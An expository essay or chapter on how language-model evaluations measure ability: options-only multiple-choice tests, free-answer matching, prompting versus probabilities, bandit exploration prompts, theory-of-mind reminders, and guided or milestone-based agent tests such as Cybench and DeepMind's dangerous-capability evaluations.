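A tester can measure how well a model can answer from the options alone by hiding the question. *Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) did this with four models and three benchmarks. The models saw a few solved examples and then only the four options. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, they beat the baseline of always choosing the most common answer letter. The largest margin was 33 percentage points, for Meta's LLaMA-2 70B on HellaSwag, a test of how everyday situations continue. The model picked the right ending 58.5% of the time without seeing the situation.

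To check whether the models had seen the tests in training, Balepur and colleagues showed the question but left the options blank, or printed the correct answer four times, so that only a model that remembered the letter could do well. Accuracy stayed close to the baseline. They then showed the options one at a time and asked whether each was correct. On two of the benchmarks, accuracy was lower than when they showed all four together, which suggests that the models were comparing options with each other. Finally, they had the models write the missing question and then answer it. In 43 cases LLaMA-2 wrote an answerable question and also chose the right option, and in 42% of these its question meant the same as the original.

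Chandak and colleagues searched harder for the clues by fine-tuning a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right answer from the options alone. They tested it on items it had not trained on. The last column of the table shows their results corrected for guessing.

| Benchmark | Options | Chance | Accuracy without the question | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 25% | 39% | 19% |
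| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| SuperGPQA | 10 | 10% | 34% | 27% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |

MMLU-Pro has more options than MMLU, partly to make guessing harder, but its options reveal more about which answer is right. A language model wrote the additional wrong options, and Chandak and colleagues suspect that machine-written options are easier to tell from the real answer. In one biology item, the right answer is much longer than the other nine.

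These figures show that the options contain clues, but not that a model uses them when it can also see the question. Without fine-tuning, the same Qwen model got only 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone. A more direct check, suggested by Harding and Sharadin's test for trying, would be to change the question, keep the options, and see whether the model's choice changes.

Newer models can also pick correct answers from the options alone, without special training. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, tested twelve models, and all of them scored well above chance without the question. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Some of the reasoning that models wrote before answering was shallow, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options,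 ruled out false ones or worked out what the question must have been. When a model guessed the missing ARC question, the guess matched the original in 83% of cases where the model's answer was right and 9% of cases where the answer was wrong.

They conclude that when a model can choose the right answer without seeing the question, this does not always indicate a flaw in the test or the model. That seems right, since reconstructing a science question from four possible answers takes some knowledge of science. But this is still a different skill from answering the question, and it does not help a user who has no options to offer. Written reasoning may also misdescribe how a model reached its answer, although these samples passed three standard checks.

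### Removing the options

The direct way to test whether a model can produce an answer is to ask the question without the options. Grading is then difficult because a correct answer can take many forms. Chandak and colleagues propose answer matching, in which the model answers in its own words and a second model checks that answer against the reference answer. The second model only has to determine whether two phrases mean the same thing, or whether two quantities are equal after converting the units, so it doesn't need to be able to solve the problem.

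They first tried this on MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers software can check exactly. They measured agreement with the exact check by Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance would produce. The results for Qwen2.5-7B's answers were:

- 0.97 for matching by a very small model, with 1.7 billion internal numbers;
- 0.72 for a much larger model that judged the answers without seeing the reference;
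- 0.43 for showing each option separately and asking whether it was correct;
- 0.26 for ordinary multiple choice;
- 0.07 for cloze scoring.

In 85% of the cases where multiple choice and the exact check disagreed, the model got credit on the multiple-choice test for a problem it could not solve by itself.

For questions answered in words, the researchers graded about 800 replies by hand on each of two benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. When recent models graded replies, they agreed with the human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other. Accuracy dropped by more than 20% without the options on GPQA-Diamond, which had looked nearly solved as multiple choice, and the best model tested scored 60%.

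The models' rankings also changed. Several small chat models, including GPT-4o mini, rose, while others, such as Gemma 3 27B on MMLU-Pro, fell considerably. These changes suggest that multiple choice inflates some models' scores more than others, which weakens the common defence that inflation does no harm if it is equal for every model.

That defence sometimes holds. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compares the formats on 850 pairs of answers about a single day's news. Accuracy was 86.9% with options and about 70% to 71% without, but the order of the six models was the same. With six models, only 15 pairs could change places, compared with 136 among the seventeen that Chandak and colleagues ranked. The options raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy by 22 points and Gemini 3 Pro's by only 11, so multiple choice made the weaker models look closer to the stronger ones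 than they were.

Many multiple-choice questions are unsuitable for answer matching because they make no sense without their options ("Which of the following is true?") or have several defensible answers. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions that were specific enough and had a single answer, which removed more than half of the items and left a higher proportion on science and mathematics. The reported drops therefore apply to the questions best suited to free answers. They also didn't test whether a model could get credit from the matcher by replying vaguely or listing several answers.

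### Removing the right answer

Another experiment kept the list of options but replaced the correct one with "None of the other answers". Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, made this change to 100 questions sampled from MedQA, a medical benchmark. A clinician confirmed that the new option was correct for 68 of them. Six models answered both versions of these 68 questions, reasoning step by step each time.

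| Model | Original questions | Right answer replaced | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 8.8 |
| o3-mini | 95.6% | 79.4% | 16.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80.9% | 42.6% | 38.2 |

The other three models' drops were between those of o3-mini and Llama. The two models trained to reason at length before answering had the smallest drops. With only 68 questions, the sizes of the drops are uncertain, and the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-R1's runs from about 3 to 19 points.

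The drop means that some of the original successes came from something between knowing the answer and guessing at random, such as recognising a familiar answer or settling for the most plausible option. If models always either knew the answer or guessed at random, the change would have made no difference. They would have chosen "none" when they noticed that the answer they knew was missing, and their guesses would have been right as often as before.

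The experiment's design does not establish Bedi and colleagues' further claim that the drop is a sign of pattern matching instead of reasoning. Choosing "none" requires a model to reject every other option with some confidence, which is harder than finding the best of four. A model could also reason correctly but still tend not to choose "none", perhaps because it is seldom the right answer in the exams in its training data. The drop would then reflect how the model treats that option, not a lack of medical knowledge. To separate these explanations, the experiment would have needed questions where "none" was listed but wrong. Because "none" was always correct, a model that chose it every time would have scored 100%.

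Some evidence suggests that the phrase "none of the above" itself causes models trouble. In *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025), models' scores on ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.990 with their scores when "all of the above" was added to the options, but only 0.869 with their scores when "none of the above" was used. The comparison is not quite even, because only "none of the above" could replace the right answer. Still, some models handle "none of the above" much worse than others with similar ordinary scores, so a large drop may partly measure difficulty with the phrase.

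### When choosing is harder than producing

If a question has a single right answer, anyone who can work it out can also find it on a list. But when there are many right answers, producing one can be easier than picking one from a list. Chandak and colleagues give the example of networks of points and lines. Drawing two networks with different structures is trivial, since you can just give them different numbers of lines, but deciding whether two given networks have the same structure can be very hard.

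A language model may also know which sentence is correct and still do badly when it has to answer "1" or "2", as the earlier grammar example showed. Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, tested how much this matters, using grammar and simple word meanings. In one experiment, they compared the probabilities a model gave to "arrow" and "interview" as the next word after "The archer released the...", then asked the model which of the two was more likely to come next. Across four experiments and six models, reading the probabilities directly nearly always did at least as well as asking. The two methods also agreed less as the prompt moved further from plain word prediction.

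Hu and Levy suggest that the model's probabilities might count as its competence and its replies as its performance. They tested only older models and gave no worked examples, though such examples might have narrowed the difference between the probabilities and the replies.

Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, repeated the comparison with newer models and 101 languages. Their items are pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Many details remain to be worked out" and the same sentence with "remains". The largest instruction-trained model in each of six families gave the correct sentence a higher probability in 78.3% of cases on average. When the prompt showed both sentences and asked for "1" or "2", the average was 69.6%. Llama 3 dropped from 79% to 57%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, so the prompted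 test alone would have suggested that it knew very little grammar.

Gemma 4 showed the opposite pattern, scoring 76% by probability and 82% when asked. Part of the reason may be that its probabilities became a worse guide after instruction training. Before that training, it scored 86% by probability, while its score when asked was about the same. Probabilities are therefore not a reliable measure of the most a model knows, and Chen and Jumelet recommend reporting several methods. They also found that the gap appears mainly in languages with plenty of text online. In the rarest languages, accuracy was only about 63% even by probability, so the models had little knowledge that a bad question could conceal. Adding a short introductory sentence in the language itself helped most in those languages.

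Measuring probabilities works well for testing grammar because the model does not have to work anything out. It does not suit mathematics, because a model that needs several steps to reach an answer will not necessarily assign that answer a high probability before taking them. This probably explains why cloze scoring did so badly on MATH.

How much a model writes before choosing can also reverse a result. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek, and found that all twelve fine-tuned versions they compared did worse than the originals on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points. When they asked the same 300 questions again but requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points higher than the originals. The fine-tuned models still had the knowledge, but had more trouble giving the right answer at the end of a long response.

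A lead of 1.7 points is too small to show that the fine-tuned models are better, because retraining one model with only a different random starting point moved its overall score by up to 7.7 points. That noise does not explain the reversal, because the researchers asked the questions again without retraining the models. The short format is also not always fairer. On logic puzzles with three possible answers, asking for only a letter lowered an original model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

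### What multiple choice is good for

Low cost used to be the strongest argument for multiple choice, but that argument has weakened. When Chandak and colleagues compared costs across seventeen models, answer matching was no more expensive, because models write longer replies when they are given options. They tend to solve the problem first, then go through the options if their answer isn't listed.

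A better argument for multiple-choice tests is that their scoring is objective. Anyone can check a letter against a key, now or in ten years, without trusting another model's judgement. Since a model might learn to write answers that a matcher wrongly accepts, Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting a multiple-choice score next to the matched one and being suspicious of a model that does well only with the matcher. Multiple choice also suits tasks that involve choosing from fixed options. If a program has to send each customer's message to one of six departments, a test with those six options measures just what it will do, provided the messages are realistic.

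The formats support different claims:

| Format | Claim that a high score supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Letter chosen from a list | The model can pick the right answer when it is on a list like this one | It may not be able to produce the answer, or may not need the question |
| Right answer replaced by "none" | The model can reject plausible wrong answers | It may be choosing "none" too readily |
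| Free answer matched to a reference | The model can produce the answer from the question alone | The matcher may be too generous |
| Probability of each answer | The model's predictions favour the right answer over these alternatives | It may not give that answer when a user asks |

Failing to pick the right answer from a list is usually stronger evidence of ignorance than failing to produce it, because the list removes most of the difficulty. This gives testers a good reason to use multiple choice when they want to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge. But Llama 3's grammar scores show how this inference can fail, so testers should first check that the model can handle the format, for instance by giving it easy questions in the same form.

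## Bandit games and social reasoning, where models choose better once reminded

A reminder usually reveals less than a multiple-choice question, which lists the right answer among its options. The reminder tells the model to consider something, such as a lever it has not pulled or a character's point of view, and leaves the rest of the task to the model. Experiments with simple gambling games and with questions about what people know only partly support the common conclusion that a model already had an ability if a reminder raises its score.

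### Why a player has to try every lever

A multi-armed bandit is a game named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". The player has several levers to choose from and a limited number of pulls in which to win as much as possible. Each lever pays out with a fixed probability that the player does not know. With each pull, the player learns only about the lever pulled, so they have to spend some pulls learning what the levers are worth (exploration) and the rest on the one that looks best (exploitation).

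Suppose there are five levers, one that pays 60% of the time and four that pay 40% of the time. A greedy player pulls each lever once, then always picks the one with the highest average so far. There is a 40% chance that the best lever pays nothing on its first pull, and an 87% chance (1 − 0.6⁴) that at least one of the other four pays on its first pull. When both happen, the greedy player never returns to the best lever, because its average stays at zero and the average of any lever that has paid once stays above zero. This alone makes the player abandon the best lever in about 35% of games (0.40 × 0.87).

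Good algorithms avoid the trap by giving a lever extra credit when they know little about it. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, computes a score for each lever a after t pulls:

$$\text{score}_a=\bar r_a+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_a}}$$

Here $\bar r_a$ is the lever's average payoff, $n_a$ is the number of times the player has pulled it, and c sets how strongly the algorithm explores. Suppose c is 1, one lever has paid on 18 of 40 pulls, and another paid nothing on its only pull. Their scores are about 0.75 and 1.93, so UCB pulls the second lever next. If any lever hasn't been pulled yet, UCB tries it first.

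### Getting GPT-4 to explore

Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, gave this five-lever game to three models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2. They built 32 prompt designs from five choices:

- The levers were either buttons or advertisements.
- The prompt either hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation or stayed neutral.
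- The history was either a raw list of pulls or a summary with each lever's count and average.
- The model either named one lever or gave a probability for each.
- The model either reasoned in writing first or answered at once.

GPT-4 was expensive, so in the main experiment it played only ten games of 100 pulls with each of ten settings. Winnings vary too much over so few games to compare prompts, so the researchers counted the games in which a player never pulled the best lever in the second half. This happened in 48% of the greedy algorithm's games and 2% of UCB's.

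| Added to the basic prompt | Games in which GPT-4 never pulled the best lever in the second half |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% |
| Hint to explore | 70% |
| Summary of the history | 60% |
| Written reasoning | 50% |
| Hint, summary and written reasoning | 30% |
| The same, with a second request to reason | 0% |

Only the last prompt produced adequate play. With two others, which asked for probabilities, GPT-4 also kept pulling the best lever, but only because it continued to spread its pulls almost evenly over good and bad levers.

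The hint alone did no measurable good. With ten games per prompt, the difference between seven failures and five could easily be chance. The hint may have contributed to the combination that worked, but the researchers never gave GPT-4 the summary and the reasoning without the hint in this version of the game, so how much it contributed is unknown. They considered the summary more important. In a longer test, with 40 games of 200 pulls, GPT-4 neglected the best lever in 3% of games with the summary (about one game) and 12% with the raw list (about five). Chance would produce such a difference roughly one time in five.

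*Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that models often settled early on poor levers when the prompt only implied that they should explore, and it suggests that models need to be told directly to explore. The GPT-4 results suggest that even a direct instruction may not be enough.

### Stating a rule and following it

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) measured what share of the available levers a model tries. They had three sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, each play 64 games of 50 pulls. With ten levers and written reasoning, the smallest model tried 40% of the levers on average and the two larger ones 65%. Without written reasoning, all three tried about 25%. With twenty levers, even the largest models tried only 45%. The models mostly stopped trying new levers after about ten pulls and stayed with the best they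 had found.

The researchers then told the largest model to write out the UCB algorithm, compute every lever's score and act on the result. The model correctly calculated which lever to pull in 87% of turns, but it pulled that lever in only 21% of those turns. In 58% of them (the paper's introduction gives 64%), it made what the researchers call a greedy choice, pulling the highest-scoring lever among those it had already tried. They count a choice as greedy only if an untried lever had the highest score, so in these turns the model pulled a familiar lever after calculating that it should try a new one.

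Schmied and colleagues also tried seven ways of making the models explore more. The most effective was to have them try every lever once at the start, after which the largest model came close to UCB. This shows that the model could choose well among levers once it had evidence about each, but not that it could explore, since the procedure did that for it.

Greedy play isn't always a mistake. In the twenty-lever games, the two larger models lost less than UCB did, because 50 pulls are too few for exploration to help. A model can therefore score well while exploring poorly, and *When Greedy Wins* (2025) raises the same doubt about models that do better at bandits after training.

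Newer models still have this problem. According to *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to reason at length play simple bandit games more like people but still struggle to explore deliberately in more complex settings. In *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), Akke, Yang and colleagues had five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose laboratory experiments. In one task, the models looked for the best of 1,728 combinations of ingredients and conditions for a chemical reaction. In each of ten rounds, they proposed five combinations and then saw the published results.

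Exploring came up in 92% of the models' written reasoning, and their proposals usually included something listed there as a thing to explore. Yet the proposals stayed close to combinations already in the prompt. Only one statistical method in the comparison stayed closer, and it works by changing a single ingredient of the best combination so far.

Akke and colleagues then added an instruction to look for under-explored regions with high uncertainty. None of their three measures of exploration changed significantly, although they tried only one wording. Giving the models a statistical tool that learned from the results moved their choices about halfway towards those of the exploring algorithms. When the researchers also removed the list of past results from the prompt, the models explored about as much as Thompson sampling, a standard algorithm that explores through random draws. The extra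 exploration did not reliably lead the models to better combinations.

Schmied and colleagues describe a model that identifies the right action but takes a different one. Akke and colleagues think their models try to explore but cannot tell which regions are unexplored. Both may be right about their own tasks. With ten levers, it is easy to see which ones are untried, while finding the least-known region among 1,728 combinations takes calculation. A reminder could plausibly get a model to act on an answer it already has, but it would do little for a model that cannot find the answer.

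In the chemistry task, a familiar name acted as a misleading reminder and led a model to neglect a better option listed in the prompt. The reaction needs a ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal catalyst, and the prompt listed twelve. GPT-5.4 chose the best of them, CgMe-PPh, in only 5.6% of its proposals, and the much better known X-Phos in 63.3%. When Akke and colleagues replaced the chemistry with unrelated labels such as "Lamborghini" and "birch", the best option's share rose to 48.5% and the share of the option corresponding to X-Phos fell to 12.3%.

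### Knowing what Mary knows

Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs and other mental states to people. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tests models for it with 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model answers three questions, each with two options: whether Mary is likely to be aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the chips or report the mould, and, if she paid, whether that was reasonable.

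Four of the tested models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote the stories. Gu and colleagues kept only those that all three human checkers found valid. A later version of the paper added models from 2025.

| Model | What the person knows | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
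| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

Guessing would give 50%, so a score of 15% means GPT-4o was nearly always wrong in the same way. It judged Mary as if she knew about the mould. The same mistake appears in its written reasoning about a story in which Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. GPT-4o predicted that her neighbour would keep away and call animal control, on the grounds that the neighbour's main concern would be safety. It had every fact it needed, but its reasoning didn't address whether the neighbour knew about the snake. People's scores on 50 of the stories dropped much less between the three questions.

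The near-perfect scores in the first column should be read with caution. Every story is about someone who is unaware, so the right answer to the first question is always "no", and a model that tends to answer "no" would look perceptive. Llama 3.2 1B, one of the smallest models tested, scored 91.8% on that question, while the larger 3-billion-parameter version scored 62.1%. Gu and colleagues left out stories in which the person does know because a model can answer those without considering anyone's beliefs, but including them would have exposed a model that always answers "no".

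### How much each reminder helped

Gu and colleagues gave three models reminders of increasing strength. GPT-4o's scores were:

| Help in the prompt | What the person will do | Whether it was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Consider everyone's mental state | 47.3% | 14.9% |
| Think about what each person is aware of | 68.6% | 20.5% |
| Think step by step | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| Think step by step about what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% |
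| The model's own answer about what the person knows | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Both of the above | 93.5% | 94.7% |

Reminding GPT-4o to consider what people were aware of raised its score by 5 points on whether the action was reasonable, and step-by-step reasoning raised it by 24. Using both raised it by 71. The reminder identified what the model needed to work out, and the reasoning let it work that out and use the result. GPT-4's bandit results were similar, since no single addition to the prompt helped but a combination did.

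Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed less help, as a reminder of its own earlier answer raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 96.9% on what the person would do and from 24.9% to 84.1% on whether it was reasonable. With the same kind of reminder, Llama 3.1 405B reached 89.5% on the first question but only 25.8% on the second. When they also reasoned step by step about awareness, all three models averaged 94% or more over the whole test, so the questions clearly have answers that models can find.

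Gu and colleagues still conclude that the models lack the ability to apply theory of mind independently and reliably. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, found a similar effect in a small model but describe the ability as often latent. With a reminder, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in predicting what the person would do rose from 28.9% to 63.2%. The two groups disagree more about whether an ability that needs a specific reminder should count than about the results.

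### Solutions that models never offer unasked

Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, looked for a more extreme case, in which models never use an option unless someone asks for it. The option was what Shigemura calls a non-causal solution, in which a problem goes away through divine intervention, unexplained coincidence or for no reason. GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each responded to ten scenarios, five times with a short story and five times with practical advice. None of the 300 responses contained a non-causal solution. When Shigemura asked for examples of such solutions, the models provided them in 75 of 90 trials (80% to 87%, depending on the model).

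The zero is less surprising given what the prompts asked for and how the responses were classified. Half of the responses were practical advice, on questions such as how to meet a deadline, where a miracle would not be a useful answer. Shigemura classified the stories alone, and counted a solution as causal if it could be read as making sense within the story's own logic. Under that rule, a spell could pass as causal in a world with magic. A second reader might have found a few noncausal solutions. The 300 responses also came from only twenty prompts, so the reported upper limit of 1.2% on the true rate is too low for stories and advice in general.

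Listing examples is also different from using them to solve a problem. One of the requests asked for non-causal explanations "such as supernatural intervention or unexplained coincidence", so a model could comply by expanding on those two examples. Shigemura would have had to ask for a story with such an explanation to show that the models could have written one. A prompt that merely permitted supernatural elements would have been even more informative, because it would have shown whether the models avoid these endings or just prefer others. Shigemura mentions this test as future work.

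Shigemura attributes the pattern to suppression, probably by the training that makes models helpful and safe. The experiment can't support this, because it included no model from before that training. A model might leave out miracles because stories about meeting a challenge rarely end with one. The study supports only the narrower claim that, under these twenty prompts, the models very rarely used non-causal solutions, although they could describe them.

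### Directing attention or supplying a step

The reminder "Mary does not know about the mould" might help a model by drawing its attention to a question it would have answered correctly by itself, or by giving it a conclusion it would not have reached. Changing the reminder can help distinguish these two effects.

| Reminder | If reminders only direct attention | If reminders supply a step |
|---|---|---|
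| Irrelevant: "Consider what the chips cost" | No gain | No gain |
| Question only: "Consider what Mary knows" | Most of the gain | Little gain |
| False: "Mary knows about the mould" | Some gain may remain | The score falls |

If the irrelevant reminder improved performance, that would mean any extra text helps, perhaps by making the model take longer to answer. The false reminder needs careful wording because it is reasonable for a model to accept a prompt's claims about a story. Presenting the claim as another reader's guess would let the model reject it.

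The closest thing to a question-only reminder is Gu and colleagues' instruction to reason about what each person is aware of. It doesn't mention Mary, yet with step-by-step reasoning it helped GPT-4o at least as much as reminding the model of its own answer did. This favours the explanation that reminders work by directing the model's attention. Their vaguer advice to consider everyone's mental state did not help GPT-4o, so mentioning the general topic was not enough.

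GPT-3.5 answered the question about awareness correctly only 36.5% of the time, so a prompt that repeated its answer usually gave it a false reminder. Its accuracy in predicting what the person would do rose only from 7.6% to 12.2%, while GPT-4o gained 33 points from the same procedure. The content of the reminder seems to matter, but bad reminders explain only part of GPT-3.5's failure, because it would have scored about 36.5% if its predictions had consistently followed from its answers.

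A reminder made from the model's own answer contains only facts that the model could already produce. But the reminder also supplies the question, and choosing the question is part of the task, because someone predicting what Mary will do has to realise that it depends on what she knows. GPT-4o therefore already had the ability to work out what Mary knows and, largely, to predict her action once reminded to consider it. It lacked the ability to do the whole task unprompted, because it often failed to consider what she knows. Hints that split a task into steps create the same problem in tests of agents.

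Reminders can also push a model towards a particular answer without improving its understanding. When Gu and colleagues showed Llama 3.1 8B its own answers about awareness, its accuracy on what the person would do rose from 38.5% to 59.8%, but its accuracy on whether the action was reasonable fell from 54.6% to 27.2%. Saxena and colleagues found the same pattern when they put a solved question from a related story in the prompt. The model's score on actions rose from 28.9% to 66.0%, while its score on reasonableness fell from 26.2% to 14.0%. If the help had revealed a general understanding of other people's beliefs, both scores should have risen.

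Saxena and colleagues tested directly whether gains depend on supplied answers, using brief fine-tuning instead of a reminder. Before each test question, they trained the model for a few steps on related questions with their answers, or for the same number of steps on only the stories that accompanied those questions. On Hi-ToM, a benchmark about nested beliefs such as what Alice thinks Bob thinks, training on the stories did not help. Training on the answers did 13.0 points better than training on the stories for Llama 3.1 8B and 15.7 points better for GPT-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but made no difference for Qwen2.5 7B. The gains therefore depended on the answers, which may have contained facts relevant to the test question, so Saxena and colleagues say that such gains do not prove the model already had the knowledge.

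They also gave the models tables of the characters' actual mental states on DynToM, a benchmark about how those states change over several scenes, with seven or eight options per question. With the tables, Qwen's score rose from 35.7% to 42.2% and Llama's from 19.7% to 22.0%. GPT-oss rose from 13.0% to 14.5%, which is about what guessing would give. Overlooking the characters' beliefs cannot have been the main obstacle here, since the models were given those beliefs and still could not reliably reason about how they changed.

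## Hints and subtasks in tests of agents

A question about what Mary knows takes a single reply, but an agent may need dozens of actions to finish one task, and an early mistake can keep it from reaching the later steps. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent succeeds at each of them 30% of the time, so that it finishes the whole task in 0.8% of runs (0.3⁴). A tester who makes 100 runs has a 44% chance of seeing no successes, and only about three runs will reach the fourth step. The score would be close to zero whether the agent was bad at that step or very good at it.

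Testers respond by splitting the task up. They can ask the agent to do one part at a time, start it partway through the task, or have an expert help it. Two test designs from 2024 used these methods on models that are now several generations old.

### Guiding questions in Cybench

Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024), in *Cybench*, collected 40 exercises from four professional-level security competitions. In each one, the agent has to find a weakness in a practice computer system and use it to retrieve a secret string. In the unguided mode, the agent receives only that goal. In the guided mode, it answers a series of questions that lead towards the string, with one answer allowed per question, and the last question asks for the string itself. This gives three scores:

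- unguided performance, the share of exercises the agent solves without the questions;
- subtask-guided performance, the share in which it gets the last question right after working through the others;
- subtask performance, the average share of questions it gets right.

On one exercise, GPT-4o answered four of the five questions correctly, including the last, so it scored 4/5 for subtask performance and full marks for guided performance. The question it missed asked which file contained a certain flaw, and the next question gave away the answer by naming that file.

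Each model made one attempt at each exercise in each mode:

| Model | Solved unguided (of 40) | Solved with guidance (of 40) | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 28.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 36.8% |
| o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | 6 | 20.5% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 3 | 2 | 15.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 11.7% |
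| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 3 | 8.2% |

Guidance made surprisingly little difference to how many exercises the models finished. Together they solved 31 of 320 without it and 35 with it. Where a model's count changed, it was usually by one exercise, which could easily be chance. The small total gain could also come from extra turns, because agents had 15 turns per exercise without guidance but 5 per question with it, so an exercise with five questions allowed 25.

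Guidance may have mattered more on the harder exercises. Zhang and colleagues rated difficulty by how long the fastest human team had taken on each exercise in the competition. Without guidance, no model solved an exercise that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes. With guidance, GPT-4o solved one that had taken 52 minutes, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a different scaffold and three attempts, solved one that had taken two hours. On the hardest exercise, which had taken almost 25 hours, the questions pointed to the right technique, but no model could carry it out.

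The scores in the last column of the table are much higher than those in the other two. The model o1-preview answered the most questions, scoring 46.8%, but finished only four exercises in either mode. The questions had already divided up the work and put it in order, so this score doesn't show that the model could do about half of the work in a typical exercise on its own.

### Starting partway through

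Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used another design in 2024 to test for dangerous capabilities, including whether an agent could acquire resources and set up its own infrastructure. They divided a task into milestones and started the agent at each one, as if it had already completed the earlier ones. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, give a simplified formula for the resulting estimate. If $M_i$ means that the agent has completed milestone i, the chance of finishing a task with n milestones is

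$$P(\text{task})=P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times\cdots\times P(M_n\mid M_{n-1})$$

In the four-step example, 100 trials at each step would give four estimates near 30%, and their product would be near the true success rate of 0.8%. The tester would also learn how well the agent does at the fourth step, which it rarely reaches when it attempts the whole task.

The formula assumes that the agent can finish only by completing every milestone in the given order. Højmark and colleagues checked what happens when this is false, using ten tasks that mostly came from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. They made 100 complete runs of each task and 100 trials per milestone. When they counted a run as successful only if the agent got every milestone right in order, the method's 97.5% confidence interval contained the measured success rate for nine of the ten tasks. When they counted every run that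 ended with the right answer, the interval contained the rate for only three tasks, and the estimates were consistently too low. Each part of the chosen tasks depended on the previous one, which should have favoured the method. It would probably do worse on tasks where the order hardly matters, such as fixing bugs in a large program.

Multiplying success rates across milestones can also make a few failures look like strong evidence. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) re-examines a four-milestone task from the DeepMind evaluations. Two Gemini 1.0 models each failed all ten trials at every milestone, and Phuong and colleagues reported an upper limit below 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task. If a model had instead failed forty complete runs, a tester could have ruled out only success rates above about 9% with similar confidence.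 The reported limit is much lower because it multiplies the limits for the four milestones, so it depends on the assumptions that justify multiplying them.

One assumption behind multiplying the success rates of individual steps is that success at one step is independent of success at another. Suppose an agent understands its tools in 10% of attempts, and succeeds at both steps of a task when it does and fails at both when it doesn't. A tester who measures each step in separate attempts will find a 10% success rate for each and multiply them to estimate 1% for the whole task, but the agent actually finishes the task 10% of the time.

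The conclusions that the same failures support also depend on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at individual steps an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, given the forty failed trials. The answer is 185 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has completed, because it then doesn't need four successes in a row. Both figures also rest on an assumption that the trials do not test, which is that the agent is no more likely to succeed from a position it reaches by itself than from the prepared one.

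### Help measured in bits

Milestones are a poor measure of how close an agent came to passing a step that it always fails. For such steps, Phuong and colleagues had an expert choose among actions the agent proposed, and measured how much information the choices contained.

A bit is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Ten such questions are enough to pick out one item from 1,024, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If a model samples the right action once in 1,024 tries, selecting that action therefore takes about 10 bits. In general, an action that the model samples with probability p takes

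$$b=\log_2\frac{1}{p}$$

bits to select. Adding bits is the same as multiplying probabilities, so the bits for successive steps give an estimate of unaided success:

$$P(\text{task})\approx 2^{-(b_1+b_2+\cdots+b_k)}$$

If an expert supplies 10 bits at one step, 3 at another and 1 at a third, the total is 14 bits, and the estimated chance that the agent would have made all three choices by itself is 1 in 16,384. This measurement is attractive because it provides information even about an agent that never succeeds. A newer model that needed only 7 bits on the same task would seem much closer to finishing it unaided, with a chance of 1 in 128.

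The DeepMind method used the rank of the action the expert chose instead of measuring p directly. At each turn, the model produced several candidate actions, software sorted them from most to least probable, and the expert took the first one that looked likely to make progress. Choosing candidate number i counted as $\log_2(i(i+1))$ bits, so the first candidate counted as 1 bit, the second as 2.6, the tenth as 6.8 and the thirty-second as about 10.

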